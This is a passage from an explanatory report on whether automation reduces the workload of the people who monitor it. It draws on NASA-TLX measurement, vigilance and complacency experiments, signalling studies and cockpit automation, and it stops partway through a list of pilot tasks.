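# Does automation lower workload when people become its monitors?

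## What workload means, how it is measured and why monitoring may be hard work

A car that steers itself and holds its speed takes two jobs away from the driver. The driver still has to watch the road and the car, and take over when something happens that the system cannot handle. Mark Young, a human factors specialist at the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, opens the European Union Agency for Railways' *Automation and mental workload* with this case. He imagines a driver who is somewhat surprised to find that supervising the car feels harder than driving it, though real drivers may not agree. The question of whether supervising is harder comes up wherever a machine takes over a task and the person who used to do it stays on to oversee the machine, whether in a cockpit, a hospital or an office.

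Automation is the use of a machine to do all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do. In supervisory control, the machine does the task while a person instructs it, watches it and intervenes. Monitoring is the watching part of this work, in which the person follows an automated process as it runs to notice when it needs correction. Output review means checking a finished product of automation, such as a clinical note, a scan reading or a piece of code, before anyone uses it. Unlike a monitor, who cannot choose when the process will fail, a reviewer can usually decide when to look at the product and for how long.

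Workload is the demand a task makes on a person relative to their capacity to meet it, so it can rise because demand increases or because capacity falls. It differs from visible activity, since someone sitting still and watching a screen may have a heavy workload. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (1988), treat workload as the cost to the operator of reaching a given level of performance. In their account, it arises from the task, the circumstances, and the operator's skills and perceptions, so two people with identical instructions can have quite different workloads.

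### Three kinds of measure

The most common way to measure workload is to ask people to rate it. Hart and Staveland think that ratings may come closest to the essence of mental workload, because only the operator knows how taxing the task was. They also acknowledge that people notice their sensations and actions but have little access to the mental processes behind them, and forget most moments of a task as the next one arrives. People also differ in whether they take "workload" to mean difficulty or effort, and there is no "actual" workload to check a rating against. Hart and Staveland add that absolute comparisons between different types of task are not generally meaningful, because people have no common reference scale. This makes it hard to compare the workload of doing a job with that of watching a machine do it, since these are different types of task.

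A second approach is to give people a secondary task alongside the main one. If they perform worse on the secondary task, researchers usually infer that the main task has left them less spare capacity. The standard version is the detection-response task, in which a person presses a button each time they detect a simple signal. Researchers treat slower or missed responses as a sign of higher load.

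A secondary task can give a misleading measure of workload. Many psychologists, following Christopher Wickens, hold that people have several pools of mental resources and that two tasks interfere most when they draw on the same one. Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, describe an experiment by Caggiano and Parasuraman in which people watched for visual signals while holding something in memory. They detected fewer signals over time when the memory task was spatial, but not when it was verbal. A secondary task can therefore miss load on a resource it does not use. Slow button presses may also come from drowsiness in a person with almost nothing to do, rather than from a high workload.

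The third kind of measure is physiological, and includes heart rate, skin conductance, the brain's electrical activity and the speed of blood flow to the brain. These measures don't depend on the operator's opinion and can be taken throughout a task, but it is hard to know what they indicate. *Task Engagement and Attentional Resources* (Matthews, Warm and Smith, 2017) cites an influential 1982 review that found no reliable correlation between performance on watch-keeping tasks and either heart rate or skin conductance. Measures of blood flow in the brain have tracked performance more reliably.

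The three kinds of measure need not change together, since they capture perceived workload, spare capacity and bodily response. In studies of cars with driving automation, for example, questionnaires and reaction times can indicate opposite changes in workload. Ratings can also diverge from performance on the main task. Sandra Hart, who co-developed the questionnaire described next, notes in her survey of 550 studies that a person may do well at a difficult task only by accepting an unacceptably high workload (Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*).

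### The NASA-TLX and what it can hide

Most of the questionnaire evidence comes from the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. A person rates a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. Each scale is a line divided into 20 intervals and gives a score from 0 to 100. As Hertzum (2021) explains, the performance scale runs from good at 0 to poor at 100, so a high score is bad on all six.

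In the full version the person also says which scales mattered. The six scales form 15 pairs, and for each pair the person picks the member that contributed more to the workload of the task. The number of times a scale wins is its weight, from 0 to 5, and the 15 choices mean that the weights always add up to 15. The manual from NASA then gives the overall score as follows:

Weighted score = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15

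Many researchers skip the pairs and use the "raw" version:

Raw score = sum of the six ratings ÷ 6

Suppose a worker rates a job first when doing it by hand and then when monitoring a machine that does it. The last column of the table shows one possible set of weights, for a worker to whom mental demand matters most and physical demand does not matter at all.

| Scale | By hand | Monitoring | Weight |
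|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 50 | 60 | 5 |
| Physical demand | 40 | 5 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 50 | 25 | 2 |
| Performance | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| Effort | 50 | 55 | 4 |
| Frustration | 20 | 45 | 3 |
| **Raw score** | **40** | **37** | |
| **Weighted score** | **43** | **49** | |

Automation has lowered the raw workload score slightly, from 40 to 37, entirely because physical demand and time pressure fell. Mental demand and effort rose, and frustration more than doubled. Applying the weights in the last column to the same ratings gives a rise from 43 to 49 instead. The manual also calls for a fresh set of weights for each distinctly different task, so a change in the weighted score between doing and monitoring can reflect changes in what the person thinks important as well as changes in the ratings.

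Researchers have not settled whether the raw or the full version is better. Hart found 29 studies that compared the two, and the raw score was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) argues for the full version because it offers more insight while placing a reasonable burden on participants. *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* questions whether either method of combining the scales is legitimate. If ten points of frustration are not the same quantity as ten points of physical demand, it is unclear what their average represents. The questionnaire can still be useful, but these doubts are a good reason to look at the six ratings separately wherever a study reports them. Researchers also have not established a score above which workload is too high. In 2006, Hart thought the field was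 a long way from such a "redline".

### Freed capacity and Bainbridge's ironies

The argument that automation lowers workload is that the machine does part of the work, so demand on the person falls and they can use the spare capacity for something else or leave it unused. Some of the older evidence for this appears in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the best-known paper on the other side. Bainbridge reports a study in which pilots said that during an emergency they planned more with the autopilot on, presumably because they no longer had to fly by hand and could think about other things. In another experiment, people controlled a single simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. Bainbridge takes this to suggest that help from a machine is most useful when workload is already high.

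Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process industries such as chemical plants and power stations. She observed that designers tend to regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove the operator's role. They automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which is mainly monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

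Automation removes the easy parts of the operator's job and makes the difficult parts harder, including taking over when something goes wrong. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert controller who has spent months watching may handle the plant like a beginner, and has to correct his own clumsy actions as well as the original fault. His knowledge of how the process behaves fades too, as does his sense of what the plant is currently doing, which takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must take over suddenly has no time to do this, and has to deal with an unusual fault straight away.

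Bainbridge thought monitoring was close to impossible for people. Citing Norman Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s, she argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when an alarm is broken. Having operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a computer decides faster than a person and uses more information, the person also cannot check its decisions as they happen and can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge called the resulting job "very boring but very responsible", and mentioned a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process back to manual.

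She also cites a case in which a computer aid made overall performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well, which shows how automation can add work.

Bainbridge's paper is a five-page argument based on other people's studies, and it contains no workload measurements of its own. Its most useful implication for measurement is that average workload could fall while peak workload rises. If Bainbridge is right, automation lowers demand for most of a shift and raises it sharply at the moment of failure. A questionnaire after an uneventful shift would then record only the decrease.

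### The evidence that watching is effortful

Bainbridge relied on the finding that people detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. This drop in performance does not by itself show that watching is hard work. For decades, the usual explanation was that vigilance tasks required so little of people that they grew drowsy. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) reviewed the research and concluded that vigilance "requires hard mental work and is stressful". They drew on performance on different types of task, workload ratings, and measures of the brain and of stress.

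Vigilance tasks differ in how much they rely on memory. In some, everything needed to recognise a signal is on the screen, for example two lines of which one is longer. In others, the observer must compare what is on the screen with a standard held in memory, for example to notice that two lines are both longer than usual. The conditions that degrade vigilance impair performance more on tasks of the second type. This is expected if watching uses a limited mental resource and memory uses more of it. If people simply dozed off, the type of comparison should matter less.

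Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) collected workload ratings in an experiment reported in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*. Sixty-four students played the part of quality inspectors in an electronics factory. For 50 minutes they watched images of "parts", shown 20 times a minute for a fifth of a second each. Each part was a large green dot with a smaller dot on either side. One part in twenty was faulty, with one of the small dots slightly too far from the centre.

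Half of the students pressed a key when they saw a faulty part. The other half pressed the key for every good part and did not press it for a faulty one. Robertson and colleagues had devised the second task in 1997 to encourage mindless, routine responding, because they believed people miss signals when they withdraw their attention from a repetitive task. If they were right, the second task should have felt less demanding.

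The average NASA-TLX scores of the two groups were almost identical, and both were towards the upper end of the scale, far above the score for a simple card-sorting task. Detections declined over the 50 minutes in both groups. The students were also more distressed and less engaged afterwards than people who had sorted cards, and they reported more worry about how well they were doing, which is hard to reconcile with mindlessness.

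The experiment has limits that matter here. Only 16 students in each group filled in the NASA-TLX. The card sorters worked for four minutes and the inspectors for 50, so the comparison mixes the kind of task with its length. Most importantly, nobody in the study supervised a machine or did the same job in a more active way. The result is good evidence that keeping watch for a long time is not restful, but it doesn't show whether monitoring a task is more demanding than performing it. Answering that requires studies in which people perform the same task with and without automation.

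Other experiments have supported the findings on stress. Matthews and colleagues had 220 students complete two 12-minute vigilance tasks. Task engagement, a combination of energy, motivation and concentration, fell by about one standard deviation, and distress rose by about half a standard deviation.

Brain measures are perhaps the most interesting because they do not depend on what people report. Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman (2009), in *Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance*, describe experiments with an ultrasound device, worn in a headband, that measures the speed of blood in the arteries supplying each half of the brain. In one experiment, by Mayleben and colleagues, people watched pairs of lines for 30 minutes. Blood flow slowed as detections declined, and it was higher throughout in people whose task relied on memory. Blood flow stayed level in a control group that watched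 the same display for the same time with no signals to find. Boredom or time in front of a dull screen would have affected this group too, so the decline seems to come from the work of looking for signals. However, the method cannot locate activity within each half of the brain, and the idea that slower blood flow reflects a depleted "resource" is an interpretation.

### The rival account: too little to do

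Other researchers still hold that the problem with monitoring is underload, meaning demand so low or monotonous that attention and readiness to act decline. In one group of theories, which includes Robertson's, the mind withdraws or wanders from a repetitive task. Young and Neville Stanton proposed in 2002 that attentional capacity itself shrinks when demand is low, an idea they called malleable attentional resources.

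In a hypothetical case with invented units, driving by hand demands 60 units from a driver with a capacity of 100, and automation cuts the demand to 20. The driver would have 80 units in reserve if capacity stayed at 100, but only 30 if it shrank to 50. With a capacity of 50, an emergency that demanded 80 units in total would overwhelm a driver who could have coped with it when driving by hand. Before the emergency, the driver would truthfully report a low workload on a questionnaire.

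Young's article for the European Union Agency for Railways applies the idea to two incidents on the London Underground in 2018. Both trains drove themselves between stations while an operator in the cab handled the doors. In one incident, the operator did not notice a passenger caught in the doors, and the train dragged her along the platform and about 15 metres into the tunnel. In the other, a door fault interrupted a long quiet spell, and the operator overrode a safety lock and departed with ten doorways open. Investigators thought underload was a likely factor in both. However, they made that judgement after the event, nobody had measured either operator's workload, and Young is a proponent of the theory. The incidents do fit his account of a sudden demand after a period of low demand.

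Resource theorists reply that underload cannot explain what restores performance. Helton and Russell gave 266 students a fast detection task. Then, for just under two minutes, some rested while the screen counted down the time, some switched to a different detection task with letters, and the others carried on. The rested group's score for telling signals from non-signals, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.915 to 0.931. The score fell from 0.908 to 0.883 for those who carried on, and by about as much for those who switched to letters. Responses slowed by 18 milliseconds after a rest and by 70 without one. A countdown on a screen is hardly more stimulating than a new task, so if monotony were the cause, switching should have helped at least as much as resting. A follow-up with 521 students again found performance best after a rest and worst without a break.

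This is a fair argument about the task in question, which showed people a new image every 1.2 seconds and lasted a few minutes. A pilot in cruise or a driver on an empty motorway has far less to watch. Depletion may explain the decrement on busy displays, and underload the decrement on quiet ones. Matthews and colleagues mention an intermediate view, that the decrement comes from weakening executive control, the ability to keep one's attention where one wants it. Workload ratings will not show which explanation is right. Hart attributed the high ratings of vigilance tasks to boredom, and it takes effort to keep one's mind on something dull.

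The dispute matters in practice because the two explanations call for different remedies. If monitoring depletes people, they need rest, shorter watches and signals that are easier to see. If it leaves them with too little to do, they need more tasks, such as the spells of manual control that Young suggests for breaking up automatic operation. Bainbridge made a similar suggestion in 1983, to maintain operators' skills.

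### When checking costs less than doing

Output review permits a simpler calculation, since the reviewer deals with separate items and one can time each step. For each item:

Saving = time to do the task − time to check − (share needing correction × time to correct)

Suppose a letter takes 10 minutes to write by hand. If a machine drafts it, the writer checks the draft in 3 minutes, and one draft in five needs a correction that takes 8 minutes. The machine saves an average of 10 − 3 − (0.2 × 8), or 5.4 minutes a letter. If the other figures stay the same, it saves time until nearly nine in ten drafts need correcting. The time to check matters more. If a careful check took 8.4 minutes because the writer had to look up every fact in the file, the machine would save no time.

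The calculation ignores the errors that a checker misses. A writer who skims each draft in one minute saves more time than one who reads it properly, and saves even more by finding fewer mistakes to correct, but the missed mistakes reach whoever receives the letter. Time is also a poor measure of intensity, since three minutes of checking may be more tiring than three minutes of writing. The formula is almost useless for continuous monitoring. A driver who supervises a car for an hour still spends the hour, so automation can lower the workload only by making that hour less demanding. Studies of monitoring therefore depend heavily on the measures described above.

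Saving time on each item may also fail to shorten the day. At 20 letters a day, the writer used to spend 200 minutes writing and now spends 92 minutes checking and correcting. If the quicker process leads the office to send 44 letters a day, the total rises to 202 minutes, which cancels the saving. The office gets more than twice as many letters, but the writer now spends the time checking and correcting instead of writing, and may well give the fortieth draft less attention than the first. That would be a problem for any rule that relies on one person to review many outputs.

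## Laboratory simulations in which people do several tasks at once

The inspectors in Grier and colleagues' experiment only had to watch one display, but most people who supervise a machine have other work as well. A pilot who uses an autopilot to steer still has to look after fuel and instruments, and should be able to give these tasks more attention if automation frees capacity. Researchers can test this with simulations in which people do several tasks at once and a computer takes over one of them.

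### What the task battery measures

NASA's Multi-Attribute Task Battery, which dates from 1990, is a widely used simulation of this kind. It puts a simplified version of a pilot's work in separate windows on one screen. In the tracking task, the person uses a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window. In the monitoring task, the person watches four gauges with constantly moving pointers and presses a key when one goes out of range. In the fuel management task, the person has to keep two main tanks at a set level by pumping fuel from several supply tanks, using pumps that run at different rates and occasionally stop for a minute.

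All three tasks run at the same time, and the software can take over any of them. The tasks that the person still does by hand then act as secondary tasks:

Freed capacity = performance on the remaining tasks when the computer does one − performance on the same tasks when the person does all three

The difference would be zero if supervising a task were as much work as doing it, and negative if supervising were more work. A positive difference is harder to interpret because the tasks require looking as well as thinking. People may do better on the other tasks simply because they look at the automated task's window less often.

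*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) compared manual with partly automated work in 24 young adults. Eighteen of them completed four cycles of three ten-minute blocks. They did every task by hand in the first and third blocks, and the computer took over one task in the second. That task was tracking for six people, the gauges for another six and fuel management for the rest. A control group of six never had automation and did an unrelated reaction-time task in the middle block.

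People tracked better when the computer handled the gauges or the fuel, and they responded faster to the gauges when it handled the tracking or the fuel. They also detected more of the gauge problems, though this result fell just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. Fuel management improved too, but people differed so much on it that the improvement could easily have been chance. Performance did not suffer when they went back to doing everything by hand. So in this experiment, supervising a task left people with more capacity for their other tasks than performing it did.

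Automating the tracking helped people watch the gauges in the early cycles but made little difference in the later ones, after they had practised, even though their response times could still have improved. Practised people probably had spare capacity even when doing all three tasks by hand, so they had little need for the help. That would fit Bainbridge's view that a machine helps most when workload is already high.

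People also did not supervise the automated task very closely. The researchers had programmed small irregularities into it, such as a slow drift of the tracking target, and asked people afterwards which ones they had seen. People reported half of the irregularities in tracking, 40% of those in monitoring and a quarter of those in fuel management. Missing an irregularity had no consequences, so some of the capacity people gained may have come from not watching the automated task.

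Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, found a similar gain among 12 pilots, whose flying experience ranged from just under 100 to 5,500 hours. They followed a flight path, watched lights and gauges, and dealt with targets on the ground. Only the targeting was automated. In the full version, the computer found each target, identified it and fired. In the partial version, it left the firing to the pilot. Pilots followed the path more accurately with either version than without automation.

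The pilots responded to the gauges faster under partial than under full automation, although partial automation left them more to do. Hancock had predicted that full automation would tax them more, because they would be responsible for something they could not control. The slower responses under full automation are consistent with that prediction, but the pilots may simply have been slowed by having to keep a count in their heads. To make sure they kept watching, Hancock had told them that he would ask how many targets the fully automated system had destroyed correctly.

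### Automation failures that people miss

In those experiments, researchers measured how automation affected the other tasks. Raja Parasuraman's group at the Catholic University of America also looked at what happened to the automated task itself. They published an early account, with 24 people aged 19 to 43, in the 1992 report. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gives a fuller account, covering two experiments with 40 people in all.

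The participants always did the tracking and fuel management by hand, while an automatic system monitored the gauges. A pointer shifted away from its normal position sixteen times in each ten-minute block. Usually the system detected the fault, turned on a red light and corrected it within four seconds. When the system missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key before the fault cleared by itself.

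The researchers varied how reliable the system was:

| Group | Faults the system caught in each block | Faults left for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 2 |
| Constant, low reliability | 9 of 16 (56.25%) | 7 |
| Variable reliability | 14 and 9 in alternate blocks | 2 and 7 in alternate blocks |

Everyone completed four half-hour sessions. The researchers told them to concentrate on tracking and fuel, but warned them that the system was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed. The researchers switched the system off for the last 20 minutes of the final session to simulate a total breakdown.

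They expected constant reliability to produce complacency, meaning an unjustified assumption that all is well. The idea came from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who had argued that people form a fixed view of a thing when they first meet it and stop questioning that view if the thing keeps behaving the same way. A system with changing reliability should prevent this.

The constant and variable groups did not differ reliably in the first ten minutes, but in every later block the variable group caught more of the system's failures, as predicted. After the fourth block it caught over 80% of them, while detection in the constant group stayed low. When the system broke down completely, the constant group improved but still did not catch up. Both groups had detected faults equally well when they practised by hand, so ability did not explain the difference in detection.

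It made no significant difference whether the constant system missed two or seven faults in each ten-minute block. This is surprising, because if people had matched their attention to the system's record, the low-reliability group should have watched more carefully and done better. The result also counts against explaining people's misses by the rarity of failures, since the variable group had no more failures on average than the two constant groups combined.

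In a further test, Parasuraman and colleagues had people watch the automated gauges as their only task. They detected failures very efficiently, whether the system's reliability was constant or variable. People who also had to do tracking and fuel-management tasks missed the same kind of failure, probably because the manual tasks drew their attention away from the gauges. The failures were also much easier to see than the faulty parts shown briefly in Grier and colleagues' experiment, since a pointer stayed out of place for up to ten seconds. Watching a display may be far easier when people can look away briefly without missing anything.

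#### Why the overall result can hide poor monitoring

The share of faults that a person and a machine catch between them depends on both:

Joint detection = machine's share + (1 − machine's share) × person's share of what the machine misses

Suppose one person catches only 30% of the faults missed by the system that detects 87.5% of them, and another catches 80% of those missed by the system that detects 56.25%. Each person and system together would detect about 91% of all faults (0.875 + 0.125 × 0.3 and 0.5625 + 0.4375 × 0.8), so an employer who counted only undetected faults would see no difference between the two monitors. If both systems then stopped working and both people kept watching as before, the first would catch 30% of the faults and the second 80%. In the experiment, too, the variable group's advantage in joint detection was particularly large after the breakdown.

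#### Why a missed failure is not a measure of workload

A person may miss a failure because tracking and fuel management take up all their capacity, or because they have decided that the gauges need no attention and their workload is low. The number of misses could be the same in both cases, so researchers also need a workload rating or a measure of spare capacity to tell whether monitoring overloaded people.

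The other two tasks might have provided such a measure. If the constant group had shifted attention from the gauges to flying, it should have flown better, but the 1992 report found no significant difference in tracking. The tracking measure may have been too coarse to pick up a small gain, or people may have watched the gauges less without working harder at anything else. Automation that people trust too much can therefore lower their workload because they monitor it too little, which is a problem for any study that treats a low workload rating as a success.

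Real equipment also fails much less often than twice in ten minutes. In another experiment with the same three kinds of task, the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. More people noticed the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People controlling the monitoring task by hand were better at spotting malfunctions than those waiting for the automation to fail.

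In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey conclude that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They think attention is central both to complacency and to the related habit of following a machine's wrong advice.

### Which part of a task to automate

The battery automates a whole task or none of it. Real systems often take over one part, for instance by suggesting what to do and leaving the person to do it. Mica Endsley and David Kaber tested 30 people on a single control task in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). They divided the task into four functions (watching the displays, thinking of possible actions, choosing one and carrying it out) and varied who performed each. The automation failed several times, so they could also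 see how well people recovered.

When the automation worked, performance improved most if the computer carried out the actions. But people who no longer carried out the actions themselves were worse at recovering when the automation failed. When the computer made the choices, workload fell and people had better situation awareness, meaning they better understood what was happening and what was likely to happen next, but performance improved only slightly. A designer would therefore have automated different functions depending on whether the goal was the best routine performance or the lowest workload.

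Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. This may be because people had to consider the computer's suggestions as well as their own, as with the computer aid that Bainbridge described. Endsley and Kaber gave people only one task, so their experiment cannot show whether lower workload would have helped them with other work.

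An experiment with a simulated unmanned vehicle suggests that automation often would not lower workload. Sixty students drove the vehicle by remote control along a set route, looked for armed people in its video feed, and watched a map for icons that appeared, disappeared or moved. The driving was easy, and most of the demand was visual. For 29 students the computer could take over the driving, and for the other 31 it could play a sound whenever something changed on the map. Under Wickens's theory of separate mental resources, the sound should help more, because it relieved vision, the resource under the most strain.

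The sound helped students on the map task, where they classified 64% of the changes correctly with it and 44% without it. Having the vehicle drive itself relieved students of the easy task, but raised their accuracy on the map only from 44% to 48%. Neither the sound nor the self-driving vehicle made a significant difference to how many threats students found in the video, although the researchers had hoped that the sound would let them spend more time watching it.

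On the NASA-TLX, the students with the sound reported more effort than those with automated driving (74 against 62 out of 100) and more time pressure (65 against 51). Their heart rhythms also suggested a higher workload. The researchers think these students tried harder because the sound alerted them to every change that they would otherwise have missed without knowing it. They think the students with automated driving had disengaged from the task, as people do in vigilance experiments. The students never filled in the questionnaire after a run without any automation, so the ratings cannot show that the sound made the job harder than doing everything unaided.

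People may therefore feel busier with automation that helps them do a job better and relaxed with automation that contributes very little, so asking them how hard they worked will not show which system is better.

### The trade between routine relief and performance under failure

Individual experiments of this sort are small and often contradict one another. Researchers combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis to look for a common pattern. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree rises as the machine does more at a given stage of a task or takes over later stages. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

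Few of the original papers reported how large their effects were, so the researchers worked with rank orders. In each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, then by an outcome such as workload. Conditions that did not differ significantly on the outcome got the same rank. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation from −1 to +1 based on how many pairs of conditions are in the same order in both rankings and how many are in opposite orders. If workload falls significantly at every step from manual through medium to high automation, all three pairs are in opposite orders and tau is −1. If workload is significantly lower only in the high condition, the other two conditions are tied and tau is about −0.82.

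Averaged across experiments, the correlations with the degree of automation were as follows:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 |
| Secondary tasks, automation working | 8 | +0.29 |
| Rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Main task, by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |

The more automation people had, the better they did while it worked and the worse they did when it failed and they had to do the task themselves. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall. After these failures, people had to resume a job the machine had been doing for them, whereas in the experiment by Parasuraman's group the difficulty was noticing that the automation had missed something.

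The evidence that automation lowers workload is weaker than the evidence that it improves routine performance. Workload ratings fell with more automation in six of the 12 experiments, rose in two and showed no correlation in four. The average narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, even when tested only for a fall. On secondary tasks, three experiments found a clear benefit and five found none. Treating every non-significant difference as a tie may have hidden real effects, especially in small experiments. Even so, these results do not support a general rule that more automation lowers workload.

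One of the two experiments in which workload rose is Endsley and Kaber's, although they report lower workload when the computer chose the action. The two accounts are compatible if workload depends on which function the computer performs. Conditions ranked from less to more automation also differ in who thinks of options, who chooses and who acts, so workload can rise overall across the ranking even if one of these changes lowers it.

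The trade-off between routine performance and performance after a breakdown was steepest in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do, as when a medical system goes from suggesting a diagnosis to recommending a treatment. The degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. Not all six experiments tested a breakdown, so the second figure rests on very few results. Still, it makes sense that people who choose the actions themselves keep up with what the system is doing and can take over more easily.

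Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often failures occur:

Net benefit per hour = routine gain per hour − failures per hour × extra cost of each failure

If automation gains 10 units an hour in routine running and adds 2,000 units to the loss from each failure, it is a net benefit as long as failures come less often than once in 200 hours. But the failure rate and the added loss per failure are not independent. As a system becomes more reliable, people get less practice at dealing with failures and have less reason to expect them, so each one may do more harm.

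Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to Kaber, doubt that such data can predict performance in a reasonably complex system. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that experiments on the parts cannot predict. They would rather study complex work directly and draw design principles from the findings. Most of the 18 experiments used students, which supports this objection somewhat, although the meta-analysis found no sign that the trade-off was different in the few that used experts.

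A more recent experiment had 45 people use OpenMATB, a program based on NASA's battery, at five levels of automation from fully manual to fully automatic. The automation was 50%, 70% or 99% reliable, depending on the group. Performance improved with more automation and with better reliability, and heart rhythm measures indicated lower workload. People also reported better situation awareness at higher levels of automation, contrary to the trend in the meta-analysis.

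The way the researchers scored situation awareness may account for some of this. They added people's ratings of their understanding and of the attention they had available, then subtracted their rating of how much attention the task demanded. Any drop in rated demand therefore raises the score, even if people understand no more. Each run also lasted only six minutes, and an on-screen indicator showed people whenever the automation failed. They did not have to detect failures themselves, which people in the 1993 experiment did badly. When the system kept failing, people said they would prefer a lower level of automation, so they may at least notice poor reliability when an indicator shows them the failures.

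### Railway signallers and a real automatic system

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation*, ran a more realistic experiment. They tested six signallers from a large London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there. A signaller sets routes for trains, keeps them to the timetable and decides which goes first at a junction. The experiment used the signal box's own training simulator and three methods of working, all in everyday use on British railways.

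With manual routing, the signaller sets every route on the screen. With auto-routes, the signaller sets up fixed paths in advance, and the computer sends any train that arrives at the start of a path along it. Automatic Route Setting uses the timetable and the trains' positions and delays to determine which train should go first. In all three modes, a separate safety system prevents conflicting routes.

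Each signaller used each method for half an hour. After 15 minutes, a researcher announced that a platform at a busy station had closed, and the signaller had to route trains around it. Every two minutes the signaller rated his workload aloud on a nine-point scale designed for signalling. The simulator scored performance over the whole half-hour against the timetable.

| Method | Workload in normal running | Workload after the closure | Increase | Timetable score |
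|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual routing | 4.40 | 5.52 | 1.12 | 75% |
| Auto-routes | 3.31 | 4.37 | 1.06 | 82% |
| Automatic Route Setting | 1.77 | 3.69 | 1.92 | 85% |

These results clearly favour automation. Workload fell with each step up in automation, both before and after the closure, and all the overall differences were statistically significant. With Automatic Route Setting, signallers even rated disrupted running as less work than normal running with manual routing. They also performed better with it than with manual routing, and more consistently than with either manual routing or auto-routes. Auto-routes are a simpler system but gave much of the benefit, and two of the six signallers got their best scores with them.

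The signallers used the trackerball, which moves the pointer on the screen, for an average of 389 seconds with manual routing and 108 seconds with Automatic Route Setting. But their workload ratings must have included mental work as well as trackerball use because, as Balfe and colleagues note, the ratings for manual routing rose after the closure while trackerball use did not.

The researchers also recorded when the signallers sat up to watch the screens and when they sat back. Signallers hardly ever sat back to watch when they set routes manually, but with Automatic Route Setting they did so for long stretches of normal running, then sat up again when the platform closed. Some sat back much more than others, and some took breaks from the screens altogether. This suggests that automation let them choose how closely to watch, and that most of them treated watching a system that was running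 well as fairly light work. These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that monitoring is always demanding, although nobody tested whether the signallers would have noticed a fault while sitting back.

Automatic Route Setting also created some work. Signallers can place an electronic reminder on a piece of track to stop anyone from setting a route over it. They spent about 14 seconds on reminders with Automatic Route Setting, compared with two or three seconds with the other methods, because they used reminders to stop the computer from sending trains the wrong way. That is little time, but workload also rose more steeply after the closure than with the other methods, and signallers watched the screens about as actively as when routing by hand. Balfe and colleagues connect this with "clumsy automation", a term for systems that help most when there is little to do and least when there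 is a lot.

In earlier interviews and observations, the same research group had reached a less favourable conclusion. They found that automation had reduced signallers' physical work but might have increased their mental work, because signallers had to anticipate what the system would do. They also found that automation did not reduce workload during disruption. The experiment found that it did, perhaps because the disruption was mild. To keep other demands from affecting the comparison, the researchers chose a closure that required few phone calls and no special safety rules, both of which can take up much of a signaller's attention during more serious disruption. Each run also ended after half an hour, while real disruption can spread for hours as delays build up.

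With six participants, the sizes of the differences are uncertain, though their direction was consistent. The study is more seriously limited as a test of what happens when automation fails, because a researcher told the signallers about the closure, so they never had to detect a problem themselves. They also knew the station and could see what the computer was doing with every other train. Automatic Route Setting kept working in the unaffected area, so they never had to take over everything at once.

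## Airline pilots and cockpit automation

Airline pilots have to program their automation before it can fly a route, and reprogram it when the route changes, whereas a signaller can leave Automatic Route Setting to work from the timetable. Automation therefore gives pilots a new task as well as relieving them of old ones. Pilots also work in pairs, so airlines and regulators can ask whether automation has freed enough capacity for one pilot to go and sleep.

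### What the automation does and what it leaves to pilots

An autopilot moves the controls to hold a heading, altitude or speed that the pilots have chosen. A flight management computer stores the whole route and calculates how the autopilot should follow it. *Thoughts in Flight* (Casner and Schooler, 2014) illustrates the work this saves with an example of a descent. An aircraft cruising at 39,000 feet has to cross a certain point at 16,000 feet, so it must descend 23,000 feet. At 2,000 feet a minute, this takes 11.5 minutes. At 300 knots, or 5 nautical miles a minute, the aircraft travels 57.5 nautical miles in that time, so it must start descending at least that far before the point.

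On a Boeing 747-400, pilots can leave this calculation to the computer or estimate the distance themselves and set each new altitude and speed on a panel. The autopilot flies the aircraft either way. Pilots who use the computer still have to enter the route with its altitude and speed limits, check each other's entries, and monitor whether the aircraft does what they expected.

Pilots can do most of the programming before departure or in cruise, when they have time. A late change of runway moves it to one of the busiest parts of the flight. Suppose a controller assigns a different runway when the crew has 30 nautical miles left to fly. Details vary between aircraft and airlines, but the pilots would typically have to:

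1. read back the instruction and decide whether they can accept it;
2. select the new runway and approach in the computer, which replaces the last part of the route;
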